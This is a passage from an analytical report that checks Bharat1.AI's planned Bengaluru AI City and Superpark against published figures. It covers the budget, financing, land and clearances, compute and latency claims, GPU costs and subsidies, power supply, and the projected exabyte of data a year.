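Bharat1.AI opened the Superpark in an existing building, so it did not have to buy land or construct a building, as it would for the AI City. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of an investor, a lender, a site or a building permit application. The reported budget would probably pay for ordinary offices, but would leave little for laboratories, robots and chips.

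### Where the $650 million figure comes from

The only published budget for the AI City is $650 million, and nobody has publicly taken responsibility for it. In April, clickerchoice divided it into $250 million of equity, which investors provide in exchange for shares, and $400 million of debt. It credited "earlier media reports" without naming any, so the figure can't be traced further. Soni mentioned neither money nor land in his February interview with Deccan Herald, *Humans, agents, robots to work together in B'luru by 2029*. The figure may come from a founder's remark or an early business plan, so it is best read as a target.

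Neysa's fundraising in the same month was much firmer. Frontier Enterprise's *Blackstone, co-investors enable Neysa to raise up to $1.2 billion* reported that the equity investors had entered into binding "definitive agreements". Neysa also wanted $600 million of debt, but this was still subject to documentation. Lenders usually want the equity in place first, because shareholders take the first losses if a project fails. Bharat1.AI would therefore probably have to raise its $250 million before a bank agreed to lend the rest.

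### What the money would buy

The $650 million budget works out to about $163 per sq ft across 4 million sq ft. If the 4 million includes the Superpark, only 3.5 million sq ft remain to be built, and the budget per sq ft rises to $186.

Finished offices in Bengaluru can cost slightly less than that. Elevator World's *REIT To Fund New Office Project in Bengaluru Suburb* (2025) reported that CapitaLand India Trust, a Singapore-based property fund, had agreed to pay 14.7 billion rupees for 1.13 million sq ft in Nagawara, in north Bengaluru. That is about 13,000 rupees per sq ft, or $145 at 90 rupees to the dollar, and probably includes the land and the developer's profit. At the same price, 4 million sq ft would cost $578 million and leave $72 million for everything else.

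Construction alone is cheaper. The developer Sumadhura expected to spend about Rs 2,000 crore (a crore is 10 million) on a housing project with 2.5 million sq ft of saleable space in east Bengaluru, according to Outlook Business' *Sumadhura Group to invest 2000 cr on construction of housing project*. That is Rs 8,000 ($89) per sq ft. At that rate, the AI City's buildings would cost about $356 million, though this is only a rough guide because homes and offices differ inside.

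Land would be an additional cost, and nobody has published a price for it. Storyboard18's *TCS signs Rs2,130 crore lease in Bengaluru* reported that the IT services company TCS paid Rs 690 crore for 37 acres in an industrial cluster in Kochi. At that price, 70 acres would cost roughly $145 million, though land in Bengaluru's technology corridor could well cost more. After construction and land at the Kochi price, $149 million, or $37 per sq ft, would remain for roads, furniture, laboratories, robots and computing.

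If Bharat1.AI spent a third of the remaining $149 million on GPUs, it would get only about 830 at $60,000 each, including the surrounding equipment. That price is an upper estimate based on Neysa's planned $1.2 billion, which would help install more than 20,000 GPUs.

TCS has also bought two projects in Bengaluru that should provide 25,000 seats, one for each person planned for the AI City. Storyboard18 put the combined price at Rs 3,875 crore ($431 million) for roughly 4.7 million sq ft. TCS paid only about a third as much per sq ft for the larger project as for the smaller one, so it probably bought mostly land or unfinished buildings there and would have to spend more. Even so, $650 million looks realistic for 25,000 office seats, though it looks low for a district that is also supposed to have thousands of robots.

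### Whether rents could cover the debt

The $400 million (Rs 3,600 crore) of debt makes up 62% of the reported budget. PropNewsTime's *Google secures 870,000 sq ft office space in Bengaluru* (2025) lists rates of 7.25 to 8.45% for term loans from the State Bank of India. At the top rate, interest on the AI City's debt would be Rs 304 crore ($34 million) a year. Repaying the loan with interest in equal annual payments over 15 years would take Rs 432 crore a year. A new company with an unbuilt project would probably pay a higher rate.

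Recent rents in Bengaluru vary widely. TCS pays Rs 66.5 per sq ft a month in Electronic City, in the south, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Rents Over ₹2,000 Cr Office Space in Bengaluru*. Google's lease on the Outer Ring Road works out at Rs 86. Ecoworld, a large campus on the same road, averages Rs 105, according to its owner, the property fund Brookfield India REIT. The table applies these rents to 4 million sq ft. A figure above 100% means that even a full district would not earn enough.

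| Monthly rent per sq ft | Yearly rent if full | Occupancy needed for interest | Occupancy needed for interest and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rs 66.5 (TCS) | Rs 319 crore | 95% | 135% |
| Rs 86 (Google) | Rs 414 crore | 74% | 104% |
| Rs 105 (Ecoworld) | Rs 504 crore | 60% | 86% |

Only the highest rent would cover the full cost of the loan. Ecoworld had 94% of its space let in June 2026, so letting 86% is possible for an established campus with large corporate tenants, but it would be harder for a new district full of startups.

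The table also assumes that every square foot earns rent. If a fifth of the AI City were test halls that earned nothing, the company would have to let 92% of the remaining space at Google's rent just to pay the interest. Rent increases would reduce the share it has to let. The rent in TCS's lease, for example, rises by 12% every three years, and an increase of that size would cut the 95% in the first row to 85%.

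The company would also have to pay interest before it collected any rent. If it borrowed the $400 million evenly over three years of construction, that interest would come to about $51 million, a third of the $149 million left after construction and land.

### What RGA could contribute

The obvious local source of money is Kupendra's family group, whose finances are partly public in ICRA's credit reports. Company records support the family's connection to RGA. Tofler's *Sireesh Holdings Private Limited* lists Sireesh Kupendra on a board with Kupendra Reddy Dasareddy, who is also a director of RGA Software Systems. ICRA reported in March 2025 that RGA Software Systems had transferred its rental business to the firm that became RGA Software Parks LLP. The shared directors are consistent with RGA being the family's business, but they don't prove who owns the shares.

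RGA Software Parks had leased out about 81% of its 3.6 million sq ft by May 2026, up from 76% in March 2025, according to ICRA. In the year to March 2026 it had an income of Rs 361 crore and an operating profit, before interest and tax, of about Rs 231 crore, or 64% of income. This established portfolio is almost as large as the planned AI City, but its operating profit is too small to pay even the interest on $400 million. The AI City might charge higher rents for new buildings, but it would need an operating profit about a third larger than RGA's to cover that interest.

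The firm has room to borrow. It had no debt in March 2026 and held Rs 356 crore in cash and liquid investments. The group has also managed a large debt before. ICRA reported that RGA Software Systems cut its borrowing from Rs 1,005 crore in 2018 to Rs 49 crore in 2023.

RGA Software Parks now plans to borrow about Rs 800 crore for a hotel, completed buildings "and/or land". Some of that land could be for the AI City, but ICRA does not mention the project, and the whole loan would be less than a quarter of the $400 million. ICRA warned that it could lower the firm's rating if its debt or its investments in group companies rose significantly. Guaranteeing the AI City's loans could therefore make RGA's own borrowing more expensive.

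The family is also unlikely to provide all the equity. D. Kupendra Reddy, a politician and infrastructure developer, appears to be the RGA director. He declared family assets of Rs 817 crore when he stood for parliament's upper house, according to Deccan Herald's *Rajya Sabha polls Kupendra Reddy richest in crorepati club* (2022). That is a little over a third of the Rs 2,250 crore needed. The family's wealth may have grown since, but the project would almost certainly need outside shareholders.

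Bharat1.AI could reduce how much it has to raise by sharing the project with a landowner or a property fund. Sumadhura has a joint development agreement, in which a landowner contributes the plot, usually in return for part of the finished space or the income. A similar deal would save Bharat1.AI the price of the land but leave it less rent to repay the loan. In Nagawara, CapitaLand India Trust is paying for the construction and will own the finished offices. A similar buyer could replace much of the bank loan, though a property fund would probably want floors it could let to any tenant.

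### The 70 acres

Seventy acres is about 3.05 million sq ft, so 4 million sq ft of floor space would give a floor area ratio (floor space divided by plot area) of 1.3. That is low for a Bengaluru office campus. Ecoworld's ratio is about 3.7, and the developer Sattva plans 2.7 million sq ft on 17 acres, a ratio of 3.6, according to Book New Property's *Sattva Group Plans 2.7 Million Sq Ft Commercial Project on Sarjapur–Marathahalli Road* (2026).

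At Ecoworld's density, the AI City's buildings would need only 25 acres. The other 45 could hold streets, yards and test tracks, so the low ratio of floor space to land suits a place for testing robots and vehicles. But the rent from each square foot also has to cover the cost of more land.

The planned 160 sq ft per person is close to the space in an ordinary office. Address Advisors advertises furnished floors in RGA Tech Park with 374 seats in 54,777 sq ft, or 146 sq ft each. At that density, the AI City would have little indoor space for laboratories unless many of the 25,000 people share desks or work elsewhere.

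Nobody has published who owns the 70 acres or exactly where they are. RGA's existing park is at most part of the site, because Banerjee described the city as a later and larger project. The 3.6 million sq ft of offices in ICRA's reports can't be the district, because they are in Bellandur and Electronic City. The only floor space known to have been built is the Superpark's 500,000 sq ft, an eighth of the planned total.

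### From land to an occupied building

A developer first has to find out who owns each plot and whether the zoning allows offices there. Karnataka keeps land records in several systems, including Bhoomi for farmland, Kaveri for registered deeds and E-Aasthi for urban property. The state has proposed combining them, according to NBR Group's *The Skyline Of His Dreams*. The local development plan lists permitted uses, and farmland must also be officially converted to another use.

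These records can conflict. In a case at the National Green Tribunal, India's environmental court, officials who inspected a Bengaluru building site found that the village map showed a drain across it, while the 2015 development plan showed none. The developer had received approval for its site plan almost a year before the inspection. A 70-acre site probably combines many plots, and any of them could have a similar conflict in its records.

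The project then needs environmental clearance from the state authority, SEIAA Karnataka. The authority cleared one project ten weeks after the application (SEIAA Karnataka, 2025) and another in about seven weeks, but took eight months to decide on a third. The AI City would be bigger, at 4 million sq ft (about 372,000 square metres), or three times the size of the project cleared in seven weeks. Indian rules normally require a full impact study above 150,000 square metres.

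An environmental clearance would resolve several open questions because it identifies the land by survey number and gives the floor area. One issued by SEIAA Karnataka also states the allowed floor area ratio, which was 1.75 for that plot. A search for the AI City's clearance would need to include RGA companies and local landowners as well as Bharat1.AI, since the applicant may be whoever holds the land.

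The steps after clearance are approval of the building plans, construction, connections to power and water, and an occupancy certificate, which confirms that people may use the building. In the table, the clearance times come from the three decisions, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Where it would show | Time to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Title and zoning | Land record systems, development plan | 6 months or more |
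| Environmental clearance | Parivesh, the national clearance website | 2–8 months |
| Plan approval | City or local planning authority | 2–6 months |
| Construction of a first large building | The site itself, satellite images | 24–36 months |
| Power and water connections | Electricity company, water board | During construction |
| Occupancy certificate | The authority that approved the plans | 1–3 months |

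The quickest route takes 35 months, one month less than the 36 Bharat1.AI allowed itself in February 2026. If the company started looking for land in December 2026, it would finish in November 2029, nine months late. If it already had correctly zoned land, it would finish around May 2029, still three months late. It could meet the deadline if it has made unannounced progress, or if the first testbed uses existing buildings and roads.

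Other projects suggest the full 4 million sq ft would take far longer. The Nagawara offices, with little more than a quarter of the AI City's floor space, are due to change hands in the first half of 2030, about five years after the agreement. Bagmane Group's *Bagmane Solarium City* describes an 82-acre campus in east Bengaluru, launched in 2017, with 3.8 million sq ft completed and another 1 million under construction. At that pace, the 3.5 million sq ft beyond the Superpark would take about eight years. Developers often wait for tenants before starting the next building, so a company with enough money and demand could build faster. But clickerchoice's suggestion that the AI City would be built "over the next couple of years" is not realistic for the whole district.

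RGA's planned 200-room hotel in Mysore, south-west of Bengaluru, is also progressing slowly. RGA was still waiting for approvals in June 2026, and ICRA expects the hotel to be finished by the financial year ending in March 2030, more than a year after the AI City testbed is due. The borrowing planned for the hotel and other purchases is scheduled a year later in ICRA's 2026 report than in its 2025 report.

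### Water and traffic near Sarjapur

If the AI City is built near the Superpark, water could limit its size. Many of Bengaluru's outer districts depend on boreholes and tanker lorries. A housing project of about 48,000 square metres in the Sarjapura area would need 185,000 litres of water a day and almost 1 MW of power, according to its clearance from SEIAA Karnataka. At the same rate per square metre, the AI City would need about 1.4 million litres a day, or 120 tankers of 12,000 litres each, and 7.7 MW. Office workers use less water than residents, but cooling a large number of GPUs could cancel out that saving, and the GPUs would need extra power.

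In its *Proceedings of 253rd SEIAA Meeting* (2025), the state authority, SEIAA Karnataka, requires a developer to build wells that refill the groundwater, in proportion to the water the project uses. A developer without enough open ground has to build them in nearby parks or schools. The AI City should have room for its own wells, since it has 45 acres outside its buildings.

Traffic would be harder to fix within the site. If a quarter of the 25,000 people drove alone, they would bring 6,250 cars. Assuming a busy city road carries 800 cars an hour per lane, that would fill between two and three lanes for a three-hour morning rush. Sattva's offices would add about 17,000 workers in the same part of the city if each worker had 160 sq ft. Address Advisors advertises Yellow Line metro stations within walking distance of RGA Tech Park, but it describes metro access as "upcoming" on the same page,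 and the Yellow Line runs through Electronic City, several kilometres away. Without a nearby station, the district would depend heavily on buses, and carrying all 25,000 people would take 500 full 50-seat buses every morning.

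## Find out where the AI models would be trained

Bharat1.AI advertises the Superpark for training, fine-tuning and inference, but tenants would almost certainly have to train large models in data centres elsewhere, probably hundreds of kilometres from Bengaluru. The building may have enough GPUs for smaller jobs, but as of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have published the number of GPUs or the power available to run them.

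### GPUs in the building

The only known statement that the park has GPUs is Soni's remark to TelecomLive. The February statement in SMEStreet describes the campus as "purpose-built for high-density compute", which normally means rooms that can power and cool far more computing equipment than an office can. That seems inconsistent with a campus inside an existing office park, though the company may have refitted some floors.

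Electricity would limit how many GPUs the building could hold. A server with eight widely used NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 100 such servers, holding 800 GPUs, would draw about 1 megawatt before cooling. The housing project near Sarjapura with about the same floor area as the Superpark would need almost 1 megawatt in total. An office uses more power than homes, but 800 GPUs would still be a large addition. NVIDIA's newer racks hold 72 GPUs, need liquid cooling and draw more than 120 kilowatts each, which few office floors could supply.

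A room with 64 H100s would draw about 80 kilowatts and would be much easier to add. It would suit fine-tuning, small models and the software for robots in the building. But a training run that takes 1,000 GPUs 30 days would occupy those 64 for more than 15 months. The local electricity company should have a record of the building's approved electrical load, which would set an upper limit on the number of GPUs.

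### What Neysa and Lightstorm operate

Neysa, Bharat1.AI's neocloud partner, had only about 1,200 GPUs when Blackstone invested, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Blackstone Leads $600 Million Funding Round in AI Cloud Startup Neysa*. If the 60 startups expected in the Superpark had shared them equally, each would have had 20, with none left for Neysa's other customers.

Neysa has since expanded, but not near the Superpark. Telecompaper's *Nokia delivers AI networking fabric for Neysa's AMD Instinct MI350X GPU cluster* reports that Neysa's cluster of AMD chips is running in Mumbai and will handle training, fine-tuning and inference. The next large site is in Noida, outside Delhi. The data centre operator STTGDC opened a 22 MW building there in November, and Neysa plans to install up to 9,000 GPUs in a first phase, according to Makhana Mornings' *STTGDC’s Noida opening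 puts the next stage of AI infrastructure in focus* (2026). Those GPUs should start running in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest, too late for the Superpark's first year.

Lightstorm sells fibre links between data centres and cloud providers. It claims more than 120 connected data centres, links of 10, 100 and 400 gigabits per second, and 99.99% uptime within cities (at most about 53 minutes of outage a year), according to BTW Media's *Lightstorm and the fibre bargain behind India's AI racks*. In August 2026 Lightstorm launched a fibre network across southern India, with an undersea extension to Singapore and Malaysia. W.Media's *Lightstorm secures US$ 261 million debt facility to launch India’s AI Superhighway* (2026) reports that a group of lenders led by IndusInd Bank is financing the network.

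Only clickerchoice names the two companies as partners, and neither appears to have commented publicly on the Superpark. Lightstorm is probably the intended supplier of the connection, because its fastest listed link matches the speed that Bharat1.AI advertises. It is unknown whether Lightstorm has installed a link of that speed.

### How much data the link could carry

Bharat1.AI promises connections of "up to 400 Gbps" (gigabits per second). A byte is eight bits, so the link could carry up to 50 gigabytes per second. At that speed, transferring a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take about 5.6 hours.

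The April article in clickerchoice gives the speed as "400 GBps". The capital B means gigabytes, which would be eight times as fast as 400 gigabits per second and would transfer a petabyte in 42 minutes. The company's statement and IANS both use gigabits, so the capital B is almost certainly a mistake.

The link would make large file transfers much faster. Sarvam AI, an Indian startup, has released a model with 105 billion parameters, which would take up about 210 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it would take 4.2 seconds at 400 gigabits per second and 28 minutes over a 1-gigabit office connection. For large files, nearly all of the time saved comes from bandwidth, the amount of data the link carries each second. The article in clickerchoice instead credits low latency, a short delay before data arrives, with cutting transfers "from hours to seconds".

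Tenants would share the link, so each could get less than the stated maximum speed. If 60 startups used it equally at the same time, each would get 6.7 gigabits per second and would need two weeks to transfer a petabyte.

### How far a signal travels in a millisecond

The same statement promises "sub-millisecond latency" to the major AI clouds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Engineers usually measure latency as a round trip, so a one-millisecond limit allows at most 100 km of cable in each direction, even if the equipment along the way adds no delay.

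The large cloud providers' data centres in India are much farther from Bengaluru than that. Amazon's are in Mumbai and Hyderabad, for example, and Microsoft has some in Chennai. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip time for data between Bengaluru and each of these cities, and Noida, where Neysa is expanding. Real cables don't run in straight lines, so actual delays would be longer.

| City | Approximate straight-line distance from Bengaluru | Shortest possible round trip |
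|---|---|---|
| Chennai | 290 km | 2.9 milliseconds |
| Hyderabad | 500 km | 5.0 milliseconds |
| Mumbai | 840 km | 8.4 milliseconds |
| Noida | 1,740 km | 17.4 milliseconds |

The claim therefore can't be true for a GPU in any of these cities. Counting only one-way travel would double the maximum distance to 200 km, but Chennai is farther than that.

The claim could be true for a local connection point. Cloud companies let customers join their private networks at "on-ramps", which are often in another firm's data centre. Lightstorm lists more than 18 on its network. Some are likely to be in Bengaluru, one of four metropolitan areas that host about 90% of India's data centre capacity, according to KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026). A round trip between the Superpark and an on-ramp 30 km away by cable would take 0.3 milliseconds, plus a little for equipment. But a round trip to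 a GPU in Mumbai would still take at least 8.4 milliseconds.

GPUs in a Bengaluru data centre could fully meet the promise. One possible supplier is E2E Networks, an Indian GPU cloud company with a data centre in the city, according to Spheron's *GPU cloud India 2026*. Neysa could also supply GPUs from any building in or near Bengaluru. More capacity may come later. In July, Rao (2026) reported in *Google launches new AI initiatives as Karnataka pushes for green data centres* that the state was considering sites near the city and on the coast.

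### Which work needs a short delay

Most of the Superpark's work would run well in Mumbai. During training, GPUs constantly exchange results and need very fast links to one another, so developers keep them in the same building. The GPUs' distance from the developers hardly matters, because the developers upload the data, start the job and collect the model later. The same is true of fine-tuning. During inference, a chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer, so users would not notice another 10 milliseconds.

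Delay adds up when a program makes many small requests one after another. Fetching a million small files one at a time from Mumbai would take at least 2.3 hours at 8.4 milliseconds each, regardless of the link's bandwidth. At one millisecond each, it would take 17 minutes. Developers usually avoid the problem by packing small files into large ones or fetching many at once.

Robots need the fastest responses. A controller that corrects a robot's joints 1,000 times a second has one millisecond for each correction, so it should run on the robot. A wireless connection inside the building could use up that millisecond before the signal reached the fibre. Less urgent decisions, such as choosing a route, could be made elsewhere. A vehicle travelling at 36 km/h covers only 8 cm in 8.4 milliseconds, but it would cover 2 metres if a busy network delayed the reply by 200 milliseconds. Developers testing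 robots would therefore benefit more from a few GPUs on the premises than from a faster link to a distant cloud.

### What a tenant would pay

A tenant could use GPUs in the building, rent them from an Indian neocloud or a global cloud, or apply for subsidised ones through the IndiaAI Mission. The table compares the H100 under each option for a fine-tuning job that needs eight GPUs for a week (1,344 GPU hours).

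| Option | Price | Cost of the job | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | About Rs 84 an hour | Rs 113,000 | Government approval |
| E2E Networks | From Rs 162 an hour | Rs 218,000 | Capacity may require a long contract |
| Cyfuture AI | Rs 219 an hour | Rs 294,000 | Capacity may require a long contract |
| Amazon | Rs 718 an hour | Rs 965,000 | Price, once free credits run out |
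| Buying a server | Rs 2.5–3.5 crore | Not comparable | A wait of 12–20 weeks |

Most of the commercial prices come from companies with something to sell. The E2E price is converted from the $1.80 in Spheron's list, at 90 rupees to the dollar. Cyfuture AI, a GPU cloud company, gives its own rate and the cost of a server in *Top 10 GPU hosting providers in India*. It calls Rs 219 the lowest published H100 rate in India, but E2E's price is lower. The Amazon figure, from April, comes from Cyfuture AI's *GPU cloud pricing in India vs global providers*, where a high Amazon price helps the company's case. Neysa's prices for Superpark tenants are unknown.

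Amazon may still be the cheapest choice for a new startup. Venture-backed startups often receive free cloud credits. The investor Rahul Agarwalla said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that these credits make the cost of computing "not an issue in the first year", but that access was the harder problem. Three-year commitments make it easier to get capacity, but few startups can predict their needs that far ahead.

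Buying a server makes sense only if it is in constant use. If a Rs 3 crore server has eight GPUs, the same money would rent eight from E2E continuously for 2.6 years, and the server's owner would also have to pay for electricity and repairs. A single startup would rarely keep a server that busy, but 60 startups sharing a few might, which is a good argument for Bharat1.AI to provide some itself.

GPU delivery would be slow, however. Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, told Business Standard in October that a GPU card can take three or four months to arrive and that the whole team has to wait for it. The payments company Juspay was also waiting three to six months, even though it had money to spend.

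### Subsidised GPUs

The government advertises a much lower price than the table shows. According to PIB, the IndiaAI Mission had more than 38,000 GPUs in February 2026, available at Rs 65 an hour. But veda.ng, an analysis of the mission's spending, argues that this price fits entry-level chips, not H100s. It also explains that the mission approves private cloud companies and pays part of the bill for the users it accepts, rather than owning most of the GPUs itself.

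The bids support that criticism. After three rounds of bidding, the lowest price averaged about Rs 115 an hour across all chips and about Rs 140 for an H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The normal 40% subsidy reduces those prices to about Rs 69 and Rs 84. E2E is an approved provider, so a Superpark tenant with government approval might pay about half of E2E's commercial price.

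Developers of foundation models, which others can adapt to many tasks, can get a 100% subsidy under the IndiaAI Mission, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. NeuroDX has already used the mission's computers for MANAS-1. Bharat1.AI's planned world models of a city might also qualify, but the company is not known to have applied.

So far, approved users appear to have claimed little of this capacity. In August the government told parliament that it had approved 237 projects for 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). 38,000 GPUs could supply that in about ten days. The total may leave out large foundation models, so the share claimed could be larger.

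A government official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India", even though companies such as Juspay couldn't get enough. Both can be true, because Juspay and CynLr were waiting for their own chips, while the mission offers approved applicants time on machines in other companies' data centres. Some of the idle GPUs may also be the wrong type, or too scattered for a large training run.

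In October, the government was seeking another 10,000 GPUs. It planned to buy five years of time on them in advance and allocate it as applications arrived. This would protect providers from weak demand and could reserve some capacity for startups, but it was also likely to encourage providers to sell GPU time abroad at commercial rates, which could leave less for Indian users later.

Much larger commercial supplies are planned. Yotta plans to order 95,000 NVIDIA GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). Its campuses are in Navi Mumbai, next to Mumbai, and Greater Noida, according to Puri. ServerNews' *CoreWeave получит 240 МВт в индийском кампусе AdaniConneX Taloja* (2026) reported in October that the American neocloud CoreWeave plans a 240 MW AI cloud, also in Navi Mumbai. By 2029 the Superpark's tenants should have much more choice, but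 the largest clusters will probably still be far from Bengaluru.

### Solar power and small reactors

If the large training runs take place elsewhere, the AI City could run on a modest power supply. It would need about 7.7 MW if it used power at the same rate as the Sarjapura housing project. A third of its leftover budget might buy 830 GPUs, which would add a little over 1 MW. Some reports mention solar power and small nuclear reactors as sources for the district. The company's February statement mentions neither, and nobody appears to have published a capacity, supplier or location for them.

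On-site solar panels could be working by 2029 but would meet only a small part of the demand. If the buildings averaged ten storeys, their roofs would total about 400,000 sq ft, enough for 4 MW of panels at roughly 100 sq ft per kilowatt. Because of nights and clouds, panels in India average about a fifth of their maximum output, so the roofs would supply about 0.8 MW. Covering all 45 acres of open ground might add 2 MW, but it would leave no room for streets and test tracks.

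The district could instead buy power from a distant solar farm through the grid, which Indian rules already allow large users to do. This is the most realistic way to make the solar claim true by 2029. The district would still need power from batteries or other grid sources at night.

A nuclear reactor would not be ready by 2029, when the AI City testbed is due. Only the state could run nuclear plants in India until the SHANTI Act of December 2025, which opened the industry to private companies and allows up to 49% foreign investment, according to Nuclear Business Platform's *The $200 Billion Convergence*. The government plans to have five small reactors by 2033. Google signed a contract in 2024 for 500 MW from small reactors in the United States and expects the power only by 2035, according to Kalaari's *Nuclear Goes Private* (2026).

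Size and cost also make a small reactor less likely. The larger of India's planned small reactors would each produce about 220 MW, more than 25 times what the district needs. The government has set aside Rs 20,000 crore ($2.2 billion) for the five reactors, according to KPMG's *Atoms for net zero* (2026). That averages about $440 million each, two thirds of the AI City's total reported budget.

The site is also too small for a nuclear reactor. India has traditionally required an exclusion zone, where nobody may live, extending at least 1 km from a nuclear power plant. Even if the regulator accepted 500 metres for a small reactor, the zone would cover 194 acres, nearly three times the area of the AI City.

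Nuclear power could reach the district only through the grid. India plans two more large reactors at Kaiga, in western Karnataka, according to World Nuclear News' *PM Modi inaugurates Mahi Banswara nuclear project*, but they are unlikely to be running by early 2029. Until then, the AI City would depend on an ordinary grid connection and probably on diesel generators. On a panel at the February summit, the energy official Ghanshyam Prasad discussed data centres' need for generators and two layers of spare supply, according to Digital Watch's *India's Roadmap to an AGI-Enabled Future*. A short power cut could stop a training run or leave a robot unable to reach the computer that plans its route, whereas offices can tolerate one more easily.

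## Test the claim of one exabyte of data a year

Bharat1.AI expects the AI City to generate about one exabyte of data a year for AI research. Cameras and robots could record that much, but keeping it in ordinary cloud storage for a year would cost more than 40% of the project's reported $650 million budget. The volume is also a poor guide to how much an AI model could learn from the data.

The company's wording has varied. In February, Entrepreneur India reported "nearly one exabyte of 4D data" a year. In April, Inc42 attributed a forecast of "multimodal" data to the founders, in an article that clickerchoice copied. Soni's keynote, as Entrepreneur India reported it, mentioned only "data". The company does not appear to have published a starting year or a list of sensors. It hasn't explained whether the exabyte is everything the sensors record or only what remains after filtering.

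### What the data would contain

"4D" most likely means three dimensions of space plus time. A 4D record of a street crossing would give the position of every person, robot and vehicle at each moment, so a developer could replay the scene from different angles. "Multimodal" means the record combines several kinds of data. Video would show a scooter approaching, a laser scanner would measure its distance, and motion sensors in a delivery robot would record how hard the robot braked.

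Fixed cameras, robots and self-driving vehicles could collect all this, and people might wear cameras too. The 25,000 software agents would add almost nothing to the total. If each agent wrote 40 megabytes of text a day, or about 7 million words, together they would produce 365 terabytes a year, which is 0.04% of an exabyte.

### How many sensors it would take

An exabyte a year is about 32 gigabytes, or 254 gigabits, every second. Divided among 25,000 people, it is 40 terabytes each per year, or 10 megabits per second, enough for one good high-definition camera running day and night. If the sensors recorded only during 2,000 working hours a year, each person would have to generate about 44 megabits per second, the output of four to five such cameras.

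The table shows how many sources of each kind would produce an exabyte by themselves. The data rates are rough assumptions.

| Source | Data rate | Hours a year | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, compressed video | 10 megabits per second | 8,760 | 25,400 |
| Person wearing three cameras, compressed video | 30 megabits per second | 2,000 | 37,000 |
| Robot or vehicle with eight cameras and a laser scanner | 246 megabits per second | 2,000 | 4,500 |
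| Fixed camera, uncompressed video | 1,490 megabits per second | 8,760 | 170 |

The "thousands of robots" in Soni's plan could therefore supply much of the exabyte. But 170 cameras could supply all of it if the company stored their video uncompressed. Compression discards detail that viewers rarely notice, so those 170 cameras would capture far less of the district's life than 25,400 cameras storing compressed video. The company could reach its target by changing the video format, without recording any more of the district.

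Moving the data would be harder. Sending an exabyte over the Superpark's advertised 400-gigabit link would take about 231 days at full speed. If the sensors recorded only on 250 working days a year, they would produce 4 petabytes a day, which would take 22 hours to send. That would leave almost no capacity for the tenants' own work, so the district would need more links or a large amount of on-site storage.

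### What storage would cost

Amazon's standard storage in Mumbai costs about Rs 2.1 per gigabyte a month, according to Precisiontech's *Authorized AWS Partner*, a reseller's price guide. At that price, storing an exabyte would cost Rs 210 crore a month, or Rs 2,520 crore ($280 million) a year. Toor, of the storage company Cloudian, gives Amazon's 2026 American list price for large volumes as $0.021 per gigabyte a month, which comes to $252 million a year for an exabyte. A customer this large would probably negotiate a discount.

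The bill would also grow every year. The archive would fill gradually, so the first year would cost about half the full amount, or Rs 1,260 crore. In the second year the archive would grow from one exabyte to two, and the cost would triple to Rs 3,780 crore.

Amazon's cheapest archive storage in Mumbai costs about Rs 0.16 per gigabyte a month, which reduces the price of storing an exabyte to Rs 192 crore ($21 million) a year. Files take hours to retrieve, which is acceptable for backups but not for training, which may require reading the same recordings repeatedly.

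Bharat1.AI could buy its own hard drives instead. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* lists a 24-terabyte drive at $500. One copy of an exabyte would fill about 41,700 of them and cost $21 million, not counting servers, electricity and replacements. A backup copy would bring the cost to $42 million for each year's data. That is more than a quarter of the $149 million that might remain after construction and land.

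The drives may also be hard to get. *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in August that the manufacturer Seagate's business customers were already trying to secure drives for 2029, the year the AI City testbed is due. Seagate was also earning more per terabyte, according to *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026). Its rival Western Digital raised its average price per terabyte by 28% in a year, according to *西部数据电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the company's October earnings call. Western Digital could see orders from its seven largest customers as far ahead as 2030 or 2031, but it planned to fit more data on each drive rather than build more drives. Its newest models hold up to 40 terabytes, so the AI City would need one for each of its 25,000 people every year.

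### How CERN compares

To store an exabyte a year, Bharat1.AI would have to store data about four times as fast as CERN, to which Soni compares the project. *CERN Tape Archive status and plans* (Leduc, 2025) reports that CERN archived 250 petabytes, a quarter of an exabyte, in the 12 months to December 2025. The AI City would have to average 83 petabytes a month, while CERN archived 62 petabytes in its record month, October 2025.

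CERN took more than 15 years to collect its first exabyte of data from the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. That data fills 60,000 magnetic tapes, according to Harris in *CERN hits one exabyte of stored experimental data from the LHC*. By June 2026, CERN had more than 1.4 exabytes of physics data on tape, Leduc (2026) reports in *CERN CTA Service*. CERN's seven tape libraries, with 184 tape drives, had room for 1.65 exabytes. At one exabyte a year, the AI City would fill that space in about 20 months.

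The rate is possible. During a run of heavy-ion collisions in 2025, CERN wrote an average of 35 gigabytes per second to tape, slightly more than the AI City's 32. But Bharat1.AI would have to sustain its rate all year. Jakub Mościcki, who leads CERN's storage group, told Harris that the first exabyte was only 10% of what CERN would have to store and process over the next ten years. That is roughly an exabyte a year, the same as the AI City.

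At CERN, a filter called a trigger selects a tiny fraction of the detectors' data and discards the rest before storage. Physicists can design such a filter because they know which kinds of collision would test their theories. Bharat1.AI has not described an equivalent rule for choosing which minutes of a working day to keep.

Leduc reported that CERN's researchers also retrieved 170 petabytes from the archive in the same 12 months, twice as much as the year before. A comparable figure for the AI City, especially for retrievals by outside researchers, would be a much better measure of its value than the amount of data recorded. Those retrievals would be slow if the data were poorly organised. Leduc found that the way CERN had placed files on its tapes roughly halved its reading speed.

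### From recordings to a world model

Suppose developers want a delivery robot to predict what an approaching scooter will do. They first record the crossing with the robot's sensors and perhaps with cameras on nearby buildings. All the devices' clocks must be synchronised. A scooter at 36 km/h travels half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so if two sensors' clocks differ by that much, the combined record will show the scooter in two places.

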